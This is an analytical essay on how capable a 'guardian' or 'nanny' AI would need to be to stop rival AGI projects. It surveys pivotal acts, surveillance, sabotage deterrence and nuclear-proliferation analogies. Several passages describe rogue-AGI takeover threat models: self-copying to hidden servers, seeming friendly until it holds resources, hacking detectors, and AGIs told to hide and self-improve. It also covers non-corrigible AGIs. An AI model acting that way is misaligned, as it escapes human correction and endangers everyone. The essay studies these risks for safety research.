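Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want AI labs to agree on limits to how intelligent AI can get, with safeguards required before each increase, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). If every developer kept to these limits, a guardian would only have to stay ahead of a fixed level of capability, and a modestly superhuman one might do that for a long time. But the limits would not bind developers who refused to sign the agreement, and those are the ones the guardian most needs to stop.

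### Whether a nanny is easier to build than a Friendly AI

People objected to Goertzel's fourth premise as soon as he published it. Yudkowsky had been working towards "Friendly AI", a vastly superhuman system that would keep its good intentions however much it rewrote itself. In the discussion below Althaus's post, Vladimir Nesov, a regular contributor to the forum, wrote that a nanny seemed even harder to build. He argued that the usual reasons for thinking Friendly AI difficult apply about equally to a nanny, which must also carry out a specific wish. Another commenter thought that anyone who could program such goals into a smarter-than-human AI must already be able to state all of human morality.

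Goertzel found the objection "wholly implausible". He argued that a nanny mostly avoids the deep problem of keeping an AI's goals stable while it redesigns itself, because a nanny does not redesign itself. He also thought that creating something massively more intelligent than oneself involves a large uncertainty that nobody can remove.

Both projects have to give a superhuman AI the goals its makers intended. A Friendly AI must also keep those goals through unlimited self-improvement, while a nanny must also have a correct description of its job. Nesov's ranking is right only if describing the job is harder than keeping the goals through self-improvement, and he gives no reason to think so in his short comment. It is more plausible that the two projects are similarly hard, especially because Goertzel asks the nanny to end scarcity and to predict what most people would object to. Those tasks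 require a great deal of knowledge about human values, none of which helps to find a hidden cluster.

A commenter, jimrandomh, liked capping an AI's intelligence, but only for a short period of development and testing. He argued that a capped AI with full control of the world would be nearly as hard to make safe as an uncapped one. Its goals could drift even if it never modified itself, because the world would change and so would the meanings of the terms it used to understand them. It could also get around the ban on unpopular actions by splitting an objectionable plan into steps that looked harmless.

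He also found a contradiction in the design. The nanny must suppress threatening technologies, but it must also hand over to a better AI, which is itself a threatening technology that somebody has to research and test first. Another commenter suggested that the nanny should suppress only unauthorised research. That resolves the contradiction but gives somebody the power to issue permits. The nanny would not need to be much more intelligent to do this, since it could settle most cases by checking a register of approved laboratories.

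Others doubted that the nanny would ever step down. Richard Kennaway pointed out that Britain introduced its present income tax as a temporary measure in 1842 and has renewed it every year since. If the nanny stayed in power longer than planned, its fixed abilities would have to remain sufficient for longer too.

### Turchin's weaker nannies

Alexey Turchin, who writes about existential risk, wants an AI nanny but thinks the one Goertzel proposes is too intelligent. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) distinguishes four levels at which someone could build one.

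| Level | Design | Main source of its ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A surveillance network that enforces a ban on self-improving AI | Coverage, with little intelligence |
| 2 | A data-driven AI built by a large international project, or a human upload | Stored knowledge, or human thought at high speed |
| 3 | "AI police", a net of narrow AIs | Many specialised systems |
| 4 | Goertzel's nanny | General intelligence far above the human level |

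They take the ape comparison literally and classify Goertzel's nanny as a form of superintelligence, so controlling it would involve the same problems as controlling any other strong AI. They cite Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then at the institute that became MIRI, who argued in 2012 that making a nanny safe would mean solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI. A nanny that requires those solutions in advance is not much use, because it is supposed to give people time to find them.

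Turchin and his co-authors hope for a "Goldilocks' path" between a system too weak to control AI research and one too strong for people to control. If c* is again the least capability that a guardian needs, and c_control is the greatest that people can control, a safe nanny is possible only if

c* ≤ c_control.

Goertzel's design is probably capable enough, but in Turchin's view it lies above c_control. A less capable system would be easier to control, but it would be less certain to be able to do the job. Turchin and his co-authors don't estimate either threshold, so they show what a modest guardian would have to achieve but not that one could exist.

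The second level includes Turchin's proposal for an "AI king", an upload (a human mind copied into software) whose main mission would be to prevent the creation of other AIs. Its power would come from fast hardware instead of self-improvement, and it would presumably keep human values because it began as a person. An upload running at a thousand times human speed would do a thousand years of thinking in a year. A large organisation already does that much thinking in a year, though less coherently, so the AI king might count as modestly superhuman.

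The upload could not watch the world alone, however. Giving each of eight billion people one minute of its subjective time per day would take about 5,600 copies running without rest. It is also supposed to gain global power through social manipulation and new weapons, which are close to the abilities that make Yudkowsky's guardian so dangerous.

Turchin's *First human upload as AI Nanny* (2019) says that nobody is close to having the technology to upload a human mind, so it proposes two substitutes: a functional model of a human mind, and a group of people equipped with narrow AI. The second contains no AGI. If it would be enough, a guardian AI doesn't need to reach the level of AGI, because people would supply whatever general intelligence the task requires.

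In a similar proposal, called AI police, narrow AI (AI that is good at a limited range of tasks) would watch for anyone trying to build a self-improving system, as more limited systems already watch for ordinary crime in China. Turchin suggests that the intelligence services of a nuclear superpower could use narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage, then extend surveillance to everyone who might build an unauthorised AGI.

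Turchin and his co-authors give an alarming example of that first step, in which a narrow AI calculates nuclear war scenarios and finds a way for its owner to strike with little chance of retaliation. They also warn that other countries might launch a nuclear attack to stop anyone from completing an AI meant to take over the world. The AI in this plan can be less capable than Goertzel's because the plan also relies on a nuclear arsenal.

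They preferred that most of the world integrate peacefully, by consent, and then force the remaining "rogue states" to comply. They thought governments might agree to this after a visible disaster, such as an AI-based computer virus that wrecked infrastructure in many countries. Even in 2019, they worried that the opportunity for a single international project was disappearing, because many large companies already had their own projects.

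### Watching everyone

The first of Turchin's levels depends almost entirely on coverage. Nick Bostrom described what that might look like in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which is about any technology that would let small groups cause mass destruction. In his "high-tech panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. It continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and software classifies what the wearer is doing. If the activity looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit.

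Bostrom estimated that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the system could monitor the whole world for less than 1% of world GDP. He described it to show what reliable prevention might involve, and also discussed the danger that it would help a tyrant. The software has to be cheap, miss little and not raise too many false alarms, but none of it has to be smarter than a person.

If eight billion people wore tags and each set off one false alarm a year, there would be about 22 million false alarms a day. If each officer could check 50 a day, the system would need some 440,000 officers. Software that made a tenth as many mistakes would reduce that to 44,000. Better AI would therefore reduce the staff needed, and the calculation doesn't assume that it reasons better than the officers it replaces.

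Bostrom's scheme suits dangers that people create with their hands, such as a pathogen grown in a kitchen. AGI research is harder to recognise. Someone developing a new training method looks like any of the hundreds of millions of other people typing at a keyboard, so a monitor would have to understand the code to see that it was dangerous. Wearable tags would also miss AI systems that do research by themselves. People still have to buy and install the chips, so a panopticon could make it very difficult to assemble a large cluster in secret. It would help less with small clusters and new ideas, where the monitor would need expertise closer to that of the people it was watching.

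The politics are no easier. On a panel in November 2026, neurotechnology entrepreneur Max Hodak answered a call for a pause from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety by saying that a ban on AI training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). This overstates what a ban on large training runs would take, because inspectors can find those by tracking chips and electricity. It is much more accurate for a ban on small-scale research.

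### Ngo's two candidates

The monitoring and persuasion that Ngo suggested to Yudkowsky in 2021 need no new physical technology. The monitoring would be good enough for the United States and China to work on a joint project without either worrying that the other was racing in private. The persuasion would use demonstrations or proofs, as well as arguments, to scare the key decision-makers into restricting AI.

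In a few lines, Yudkowsky dismissed the first act as politically infeasible or too leaky, and the second as superhuman manipulation. Ngo had predicted that Yudkowsky would not find the acts pivotal enough, and chose to spend the conversation on how minds work instead of geopolitics.

The monitoring Ngo described would have an easier task than a guardian AI. The United States and China would each need to know only that the other had no secret project big enough to win the race, even if some small projects went undetected. A project that big would probably need thousands of chips, so many copies of an AI that matched good human inspectors might be able to find it. If such monitoring led to a joint project, it would remove the two most dangerous competitors from the race.

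Ngo's first candidate is better understood as a way to gain time and combine the leading projects, which a modestly superhuman AI could plausibly do. The joint project would then need some other way to stop smaller groups once the know-how reached them, and Yudkowsky's complaint about leaks applies fully to that task.

Yudkowsky's answer about manipulation is weaker, because Ngo's second candidate included demonstrations and proofs. A test in which an AI breaks out of a secure network in front of a minister is evidence, and it would be just as convincing if an unpersuasive speaker presented it. The AI has to be dangerous enough to frighten people, but it does not have to understand their weaknesses, as it would to manipulate them. Yudkowsky would be right about what the act requires if decision-makers ignored all such evidence and only superhuman rhetoric could move them.

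Events in 2026 suggest that ordinary evidence, without any superhuman persuasion, can lead some heads of AI labs to support restraint. *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (Goertzel, 2026) recounts how Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the leading labs in September to slow down. Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly added their names, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously. But the White House pushed back, and the US government is the one best placed to impose a slowdown. The call also falls far short of the restrictions Ngo had in mind, which somebody would have to monitor and enforce.

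### Goertzel's later views

Goertzel now opposes the kind of central control that his AI nanny would need. In *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, a post from October 2025, he called halting development "next to impossible by this point". He feared that alarm about AGI would drive the work underground or hand control to a small elite, and he thought open, decentralised development was safer. He also called Amodei's proposal "dubious" in a post about it.

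He went further in a 2026 debate with the podcast host Liron Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, saying that he would speed up AI progress for everyone if he could, partly because he expects his own group to reach AGI first. He now regards a rational, benevolent and democratic world government that decides the pace of AGI as pleasant science fiction, and he sees no way for geopolitics to produce one in the next few years. In 2011 he had expected the growing danger to bring governments together, and one of his two routes to a nanny depended on that.

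He still worries most about the period between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence, when a nanny would have to operate. But he expects human-level AGI around 2029 and superintelligence within months of it, which would leave little time to install a nanny. The alternatives he sees for that period are many groups around the world with their own AGIs, or a few powerful leaders each controlling one.

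None of this shows that a mildly superhuman nanny would fail if it had the powers he once wanted to give it. His doubts about constraining AI are more damaging to the 2011 design, in which the nanny was supposed to hold both its intelligence and its goals nearly constant for up to 200 years. He told Shapira that people would fail to keep a very powerful AI from growing, because somebody would connect it to something else and the combined system would evolve. He also expected strange failures if people permanently fixed the values of one part of society in such a system.

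## The case that states and many systems could do it together

Yudkowsky and Goertzel disagreed about how intelligent a guardian must be, but each pictured one system doing the whole job. Other researchers think many AIs, companies and governments could share the job. If so, no single system has to be superior to everything else, and it is a mistake to ask how capable a single guardian must be.

### Many small contributions

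Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* in 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He thinks the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act is misguided, and that aligned AIs could shorten the dangerous period by advancing alignment research and convincingly demonstrating the risk from unaligned AI. They could also use up "free energy", meaning whatever an unaligned AI might otherwise have used to grow explosively. For example, an AI that escaped from a lab might copy itself onto a million badly secured servers within hours, unless other AIs had already found and fixed the security holes.

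None of these contributions has to be decisive. Suppose the dangerous period will last ten years, with a 5% chance of catastrophe each year, or about 40% in total. Halving the yearly risk would lower the total to 22%, shortening the period to six years instead would lower it to 26%, and doing both would lower it to 14%. Two separate groups could make these improvements without either stopping a single rival. But 14% is still a high risk, and someone who wants every rival stopped would say this is not enough.

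Christiano also disagrees with Yudkowsky about what the world will be like when a powerful AI arrives. He thinks that by the time an AI can overpower humanity with nanotechnology, slightly weaker AIs will have either transformed research and development or killed everyone by more ordinary means. He expects early systems to do impressive engineering much as large organisations do. Developers would train them on smaller tasks with quick feedback, then combine their abilities in big projects that at first include many humans. A dangerous AGI would then arrive in a world with many other AIs nearly as capable as itself.

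This case depends on AI improving gradually. If capabilities rise over several years, each generation of AI can help protect against the next. But if one lab's system goes from useful to unstoppable in a few weeks, there is no time for many small contributions to add up, and something like a pivotal act looks necessary. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky's case for sudden jumps relies on bad arguments and a poorly applied analogy with the evolution of primates. So far the leading models have had close competitors, which fits Christiano's view better, though this could change once AIs do most AI research.

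Christiano describes his disagreements as "mostly stated without argument", and he is not especially hopeful. He agrees that the world could become unrecognisable within years, or even months, of AI having a large impact. He also agrees that a policy of not building powerful AI needs a kind of international coordination that has often failed, even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to cheat was much smaller. The response to COVID made him less confident that humanity would rise to the occasion.

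### The trouble with acting alone

Many proposed pivotal acts require a lab to gain what Christiano calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning overwhelming hard power. The lab would then use it for something fairly limited, such as restricting access to powerful computers. But the same power would let the lab dictate a new world order, and Christiano says existing states would correctly see that as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly and effectively governments would respond.

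If that's right, the guardian's job is harder when a lab acts alone. Besides stopping other labs, the guardian would have to hold off the armed forces of several countries, probably including the lab's home country. A guardian that worked for a government would face at least one fewer army. The lab might avoid a fight if nobody could trace the act back to it, but an untraceable act on that scale would take even more skill.

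AI researcher Andrew Critch argues in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that a lab planning to use AGI to shut down all other projects by force would do harm long before anyone had built the AGI. His definition of force includes hacking, robots that destroy hardware, threats, and machine-written media campaigns to close competitors by legal means. Such a lab would have to hire people who could tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Other institutions would not want to work with it, and its own staff would start to distrust each other as it grew. Word of the plan would get out when people changed jobs. Competitors would then fear for their property and physical safety, and would take more risks to get to AGI first.

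These are Critch's predictions, and he had no example to test them on. He noted with relief that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to hold this philosophy. The prediction about racing still matters for the guardian's margin. If a lab is nine months ahead and its frightened rivals start working a third faster, they will reach its present position in less than seven months.

Critch accepts that AGI could cause extinction, and that one of the other projects probably will if the world lets them keep running. He denies that the first lab to build a safe AGI must therefore attack the others. He says that well before it builds AGI, that lab will have developed other surprising capabilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who didn't believe in them. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation. Critch wants humanity to have ways of destroying hardware in an emergency, such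 as non-nuclear devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse, but he doesn't want AGI labs to be the ones planning to build them.

A commenter replied that people who favour pivotal acts are more pessimistic about persuading global institutions, rather than making a logical error. Saying that something is the UN's job doesn't help if they can't get the UN to care, and in the commenter's words, "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." The history of gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, supports this pessimism. The world had not banned it when Critch wrote, although everyone knows what a plague looks like and there is far less money in it than in AI. AI might turn out differently, because a demonstration that an AI could overthrow a government would threaten lawmakers themselves.

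Another commenter described a trade-off between technical and political ability, in which the less an actor has of one, the more it needs of the other. Someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement could act without allies, and a person who already ruled the world would need no special technology. Everyone else needs some of both. This explains much of the difference between Yudkowsky's guardian, which has almost no political support, and Goertzel's nanny, which has almost universal support.

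### An immune system for AI

Critch's second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, argues that many institutions could together bring about the result that others want from a single act. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure, and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but Critch calls it a pivotal process if several states and companies design the emitters, build them and install them in their own territories. He thinks the process would be safer because it would change the world piece by piece, and easier because it would cause less alarm. He admits that it involves very difficult coordination problems, and he assumes for the sake of argument that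 the immune system would be enough.

Yudkowsky disputed that Critch's plan was less frightening than his own. In a comment, he asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He wrote that he had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such things are, and he thought Critch's version sounded milder only because it was vague. He has a point, because dividing the construction among twenty governments does not make the finished system less intrusive.

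Sharing the work among many systems may not make the guardian much less capable either. One commenter explained that engineers can already build computers that are practically impossible to hack, which run fixed code, accept very little input, and have several separate processors that check each other's results. Another replied that a detector of rogue AI could never be so simple, because it would have to take in masses of data from unsafe machines and somebody would have to keep updating it. A rogue AI might hack the detector to stop it raising the alarm, move to computers out of the emitters' range, or fake the signal that they had fired. The emitters could therefore be simple, but the detector might need to be nearly as good at computer security as the AI it was looking for.

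### Layered defences or decisive events

The commenter under *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* who compared AI safety to a nuclear power plant argued that most safety comes from things other than heroic acts. The commenter granted that such acts sometimes work. A SWAT team that stormed the control room at Chernobyl and shut the reactor down properly would have prevented the disaster. But other pressures also improve safety. Developers, for instance, may want better alignment because aligned systems perform better. Pressures like that could put the world on a safer path without any event that people recognised as important at the time, though the commenter did not claim that this particular one would be enough.

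The defender of pivotal acts saw no smooth process leading from 2022 to a good future, and thought humanity would die unless it used some new technology to stop AGI from spreading. The critic replied that this thinking keeps turning matters of degree into yes-or-no questions. People first divide AIs into strong ones that can perform pivotal acts and weak ones that can't. They then divide safety tools into those that work on strong systems and those that work only on weak ones. Yudkowsky's claim that there are no weak pivotal acts relies on the first division. If ability is a matter of degree, and several moderately capable systems can each do part of the work, they could finish it together even if he is right that none of them could do it alone.

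The power-plant comparison has a flaw, however, because a hidden project, unlike a reactor, looks for gaps in the safeguards and can choose the country with the weakest inspectors. Someone else in the discussion pointed out that many plans sound helpful but would not end the danger even if people carried out all of them. A layered defence must cover each place where a rival project could be with at least one layer.

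### Deterrence by sabotage

States may already be able to stop each other's largest AI projects without a superior AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to build an AI that would let it dominate the world, its rivals have reason to interfere because the state might succeed or might lose control of the AI. Each state therefore expects others to sabotage such a project before it is finished, which gives it less reason to start one.

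Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a ladder of increasingly aggressive measures. It starts with espionage, and they say that spying on most companies would take only an unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone. Next comes covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with training data or hackers degrade a training run. Training is unpredictable even without sabotage, so the victims might blame bad luck. After that, a state could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

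A state could try to protect its project by building it underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as building a normal data centre and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The project would still be vulnerable to hacking and disloyal staff, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore think the leading state's bid for a monopoly, such as a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence in the American desert, would invite attack. They argue that even a large lead in AI would not protect the state, because it would still depend on buildings that a missile can hit.

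A state can only sabotage what it knows about. Satellite photographs can reveal a huge data centre, but not whether its chips are answering customers' questions or training a superintelligence. If Scher is right that half of recent algorithmic advances needed very little computing, the decisive step might happen in a building nobody is watching. Even if spies find the right project, they must judge how close it is to becoming dangerous. Their government may act too late if it waits for certainty, but an early attack may start a conflict over an ordinary commercial product. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list surveillance of rival projects as a "wicked" problem, with no purely technical fix.

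They propose using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. They suggest that AIs could do some of the inspecting by reading a project's code and reporting only whether it was building a dangerous model, an idea they call speculative but increasingly plausible. This would be harder for human inspectors, who couldn't help learning secrets. An AI inspector would need to understand the code about as well as the people who wrote it and resist being fooled by them, but it wouldn't need to invent weapons or outwit governments.

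Sabotage may also get harder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which credits deterrence with slowing both sides down, warns that AI could improve surveillance so much that covert sabotage stops working. If projects also became very resistant to cyberattack, only the threat of missiles would be left, which would be dangerously unstable. Leaders would then have to choose between bombing a nuclear power and letting it finish its project.

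MAIM also doesn't cover everyone, because the threat of sabotage works on governments that have something to lose and behave fairly rationally. For terrorists and small rogue states, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on keeping chips and finished models out of their hands, as governments have tried to do with nuclear material. They don't intend the standoff to last for decades.

### What nuclear non-proliferation stopped and missed

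The people who limited the spread of nuclear weapons were no cleverer than the people they were trying to stop. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, most countries promised not to build them and agreed to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Alliances and pressure from the great powers also did much to limit the spread. The United States made Taiwan end its weapons programme in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing for the CIA left the country. Libya gave up its programme in 2003.

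They also missed a good deal. India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea all built nuclear weapons after the treaty came into force, though South Africa later dismantled its own. Inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear site throughout the 1980s but learned the scale of the country's secret enrichment programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. A network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea for years before governments shut it down. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly because of a disastrous false alarm about weapons programmes that Iraq had abandoned.

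Better AI would have helped with only some of these failures. A system that compared purchasing records with satellite images might have exposed Iraq's programme years earlier. Better analysis would not have helped with North Korea, because everyone already knew roughly what it was doing. It expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments judged that stopping it by force would be too dangerous, since its guns were within range of Seoul.

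The record of sabotage is mixed too. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert attacks on AI training to Stuxnet, a computer worm aimed at Iran's enrichment plant. Stuxnet broke many centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and carried on. To show how tempting prevention can be, they also mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and that the philosopher Bertrand Russell had earlier proposed a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Neither attack happened, and China and the Soviet Union both got the bomb. In peacetime, governments have bombed nuclear sites in much weaker countries, but never in a great power. MAIM requires governments to be bolder than they have been, or at least to convince each other that they would be.

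AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons in one important way. A country that wants a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large plants and usually years to make. Large AI projects similarly depend on chips, but a thief can send a finished model across a border in minutes. Failure may also be worse with AI, because the world has survived four new nuclear powers since 1970 but might not survive the first misaligned AGI.

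### How much is left for any one AI

How capable any one AI must be therefore depends on what everyone else does. If Scher and colleagues are right that their treaty would be technically sufficient today, and governments adopted it, no guardian AI would be needed. If governments did everything except read the code, they would need an AI that could do that. If they did nothing, one AI would have to do everything, and Yudkowsky's estimate of how powerful it must be would be much more plausible.

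Sharing the work does not lower the standard for the defence as a whole. Two governments might run excellent inspections while a third lets ten projects work in secret, and giving the first two better AI would not necessarily help them find those projects. Even without such a gap, a shared defence with a 99% chance of stopping each of 50 independent rivals would have about a 40% chance of letting at least one through. And if five governments must agree before anyone shuts down a data centre, the delay could matter more than the quality of their AI.

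In 2026 the heads of the leading companies moved some way towards cooperation when Amodei called for a slowdown and Altman and Brockman proposed limits. These measures would make a shared defence easier if the companies acted on them, but they would mainly restrain the most visible developers. Neither would let the United States and China inspect each other's data centres, and without inspections each government would have to rely on its spies.

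## Stopping a project early compared with fighting a finished AGI

Whether one AI does the guarding or many share it, the work is much harder if it starts after a rival's AGI is running. Before then, the opponents are people with computers and some weaker AI to help them. Afterwards, the opponent may be as capable as the guardian and may have copied itself to places nobody knows about. People disagree about how capable a guardian must be partly because some picture the first case and others picture the second.

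### What changes once the AGI is running

Suppose forty people in an office park are two weeks from finishing a dangerous AGI. To stop them, a guardian AI has to learn the address and get someone to cut the power and take the chips. The project may have good lawyers and physical security, but it is all in one place. Two weeks after the AGI starts running, the same raid may achieve nothing, because the AGI may have copied itself to computers elsewhere.

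According to Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), people would then have to contain the AI by cutting it off from the data centres, networks, power, factories and robots it depends on. They would have to eliminate it before turning those services back on, or it would resume. It might leave dormant copies on scattered devices, or talk people out of deleting it. If it left 1,000 copies and the guardian had an independent 99.9% chance of finding each one, its chance of finding them all would be about 37%.

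A less intelligent guardian might still be enough if people accepted a lot of damage, because switching off a power grid doesn't require great intelligence. Gruetzemacher's mildest measures against a hostile AI are closer monitoring, isolating particular systems and using other AIs against it. Harsher measures shut down networks and data centres, and the harshest shut down power grids and factories, which would be catastrophic. A highly capable guardian would be useful because it might find the AI while keeping hospitals running. Gruetzemacher also allows for cases in which regaining control is impossible, and the only remedy is to prepare well enough to prevent them.

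Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers three last resorts: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions high above the Earth, a worldwide internet shutdown, and specialised AI. Only the specialised AI resembles a guardian. Vox points out that leading models already run across several data centres, so stopping a rogue AI might require shutting down large parts of the internet.

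The defenders may not know what they are fighting. In the *Infinite Potential* exercises run by RAND, an American think tank, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack. RAND reports that about a week of game time passed before they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. That delay was scripted, so it is little evidence of how long a real investigation would take, but the players did find that they badly needed to know who was attacking.

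A guardian that stops projects early must act before it can tell which ones would produce a hostile AGI. A reader of Eli Tyre's *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* suggested that a guardian could wait until it could tell whether a new AGI was hostile, and step in before the AGI had the resources to do much harm. But a hostile AGI has good reason to seem friendly until it has those resources. If the guardian doesn't wait, it will stop many harmless projects. If one project in twenty would produce a hostile AGI, the guardian must stop all twenty to prevent it, and the owners of the other nineteen will have good grounds to object. Stopping projects early therefore takes more reach and authority than fighting a finished AGI, but less skill at fighting.

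How long the guardian can safely wait also depends on the kind of takeover the rogue AI attempts. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* (2025), a forum post, describes two kinds. In a "blitz", an AI that is superhuman at hacking but only about as good as people at long-term planning attacks during or soon after its development. It may attack even if it is unlikely to succeed, because it expects its developers to replace it within months. In a slower takeover, companies and governments deploy the AI widely, and it gathers power until it is ready to strike. Defenders have very little time to stop a blitz, but they face a weaker opponent. They have years to stop a slow takeover, though by the time they notice it they may depend on the AI to run their water supply.

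### Why good AGIs might lose

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that even powerful good AGIs would fail to protect the world from a bad one in many scenarios. Attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust the good AGIs enough to let them act, and those AGIs may lack resources. He didn't expect better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society to solve these problems.

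In a comment on another of Byrnes's articles, Max Ra lists some advantages of an out-of-control AGI. It can steal resources, lie to people and institutions, and cause wars, pandemics and blackouts. It also doesn't have to coordinate many people who want different things.

The law would also limit a guardian AI. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* explains that an AI that follows its owners' wishes would have to stay within the law, because they would be liable for its crimes. It could remove a rogue from a computer if the computer's owner agreed. Otherwise, perhaps only an AI working for the police could act, and only if the rogue was breaking the law in the country where the computer was. If a rogue copied itself through servers in nine countries in an hour, the guardian would have to meet the legal requirements of each country.

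More intelligence does little to overcome most of these handicaps. Being twice as good at hacking doesn't help a guardian whose owners forbid it to hack. Greater capability may even be a disadvantage because, according to the post, a more powerful AI would probably face a larger public backlash for breaking the law. At some point the guardian might be unable to break the law even slightly without taking over the world.

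Byrnes sees only drastic remedies:

- People could forcibly prevent anyone from creating an AGI.
- Friendly AGIs that are not corrigible, meaning that people can't freely correct them or shut them down, could defend the world.
- People could build an enormous defence against all AGIs after one of them had caused a catastrophe.

He thinks none of these is likely. Safe and sufficiently powerful AGIs are hard to build, responsible people would hesitate to use them aggressively, and an imperfect attempt could be disastrous.

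A guardian that prevents every other AGI from being built never has to fight an equal. An AGI that isn't corrigible can respond without waiting for permission, but it is then a sovereign in Bostrom's sense, so its makers must have given it the right goals. A defence built after a catastrophe would have the political support that the other defences lack, if enough people survived to build it. Byrnes therefore gives a good reason to act early, but he doesn't show how intelligent a guardian would have to be to win later, since it might lose for reasons unrelated to intelligence.

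Byrnes's case is also strongest for the first years after AGI arrives. Seth Herd, another AI safety researcher, notes that Byrnes concentrates on attacks that come before people have secured their networks, especially attacks that set off a full nuclear exchange. If the first rogue AGI came twenty years later, after extensive security work, the good AGIs might do much better.

### One AGI that somebody tells to hide

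*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (Herd, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone fails to align an AGI. In its scenario, the first AGIs do what their owners tell them. They improve too slowly to melt anyone's GPUs with nanobots, so a group that wanted to stop its rivals would have to hack into their projects and then monitor everyone. The group might not dare to try, and an attempt might fail or start a nuclear war. If no group stopped its rivals, more and more people would own AGIs that could improve themselves.

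Sooner or later one owner tells an AGI to hide, improve itself and take over. It might build automated factories underground, or in space if underground isn't hidden enough, and use them to become more intelligent until it has a weapon that will work. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma with many players and only one round, in which each player does better by betraying the others. Whoever attacks first probably wins. Herd later added that decent people would hold back longest, so the winner would tend to be the worst of the owners.

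The chance that somebody gives that order rises with the number of owners. If each owner has a 1% chance per year of giving it, the chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is about 5% with five owners and more than 99% with five hundred.

One commenter thought attack might have such a large advantage in biotechnology, but probably not in every other field. Another pointed out that each owner would have a superhuman adviser, which could warn that a fight for total control would end in disaster and suggest a way to cooperate. A third argued that more players might make attack less attractive, because everyone else would unite against the attacker.

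The point about advisers holds as long as the owners are a few governments that want to survive. An adviser's warning can't stop an owner who wants the disaster. Responding to a proposal for sharing the gains from AGI, Herd said it might keep the peace among a handful of owners, but that AGIs would eventually reach "teenagers and other malcontents". The threat of an alliance also deters only an attacker whom the others can find and who cares about being punished.

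The longest objection was to an expectation Herd added after the discussion, that the first group with an AGI would probably try to stop the others. The commenter argued that this would be illegal, that AI companies generally obey the law, and that no lab showed any sign of planning it. A government might be more willing, but the United States let the Soviet Union get the atomic bomb. The commenter thought nobody should be more than about 80% confident that the US would block every adversary's project in time. This objection makes Herd's scenario worse, because it suggests that the chance to stop rivals early will pass even if the guardian is capable of taking it.

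Herd hopes the first people to talk to a superhuman AGI will see the danger and agree on a worldwide moratorium, which their AGIs would enforce. He thinks the world could survive a few superintelligences under different governments for a while, but not indefinitely. So his guardian would have to start work while only a few other AIs were as capable.

### Where attack is easier than defence

Byrnes and Herd both rely on the offence-defence balance, which is how much effort defence takes compared with the attack it must defeat. An essay from the blog The Course Correct defines it as the ratio of the attacker's cost to the defender's. If an invasion costs three times as much as the defence that would stop it, the ratio is 3:1 and favours defence. The essay's main point is that the balance varies with who is attacking whom and what they want. A country with excellent defences at home may still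 be unable to disarm an enemy with even better defences.

An advantage for attackers helps a guardian stop an unfinished project, because the guardian is then the attacker, but it makes a finished rogue AGI harder to fight. Suppose the guardian can break into a lab for a sixth of what the lab would have to spend to keep it out. Early prevention is easy at that 1:6 ratio, but a rogue AGI that can break into power stations at the same ratio will be very hard to fight. If everyone improves their security until the ratio is 3:1, the rogue will struggle, but so will a guardian that planned to stop labs by hacking them. That guardian would have to rely on police and electricity companies instead.

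*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives estimates for different kinds of conflict, which it calls speculative.

| Kind of conflict | Balance now | How AI might help attackers | How AI might help defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Strongly favours attack | Rapid design of new pathogens | Rapid detection, vaccines that spread by themselves |
| Cyber | Moderately favours attack | Finding and exploiting flaws, copying itself | Automatic patching, mathematical proof that software is secure |
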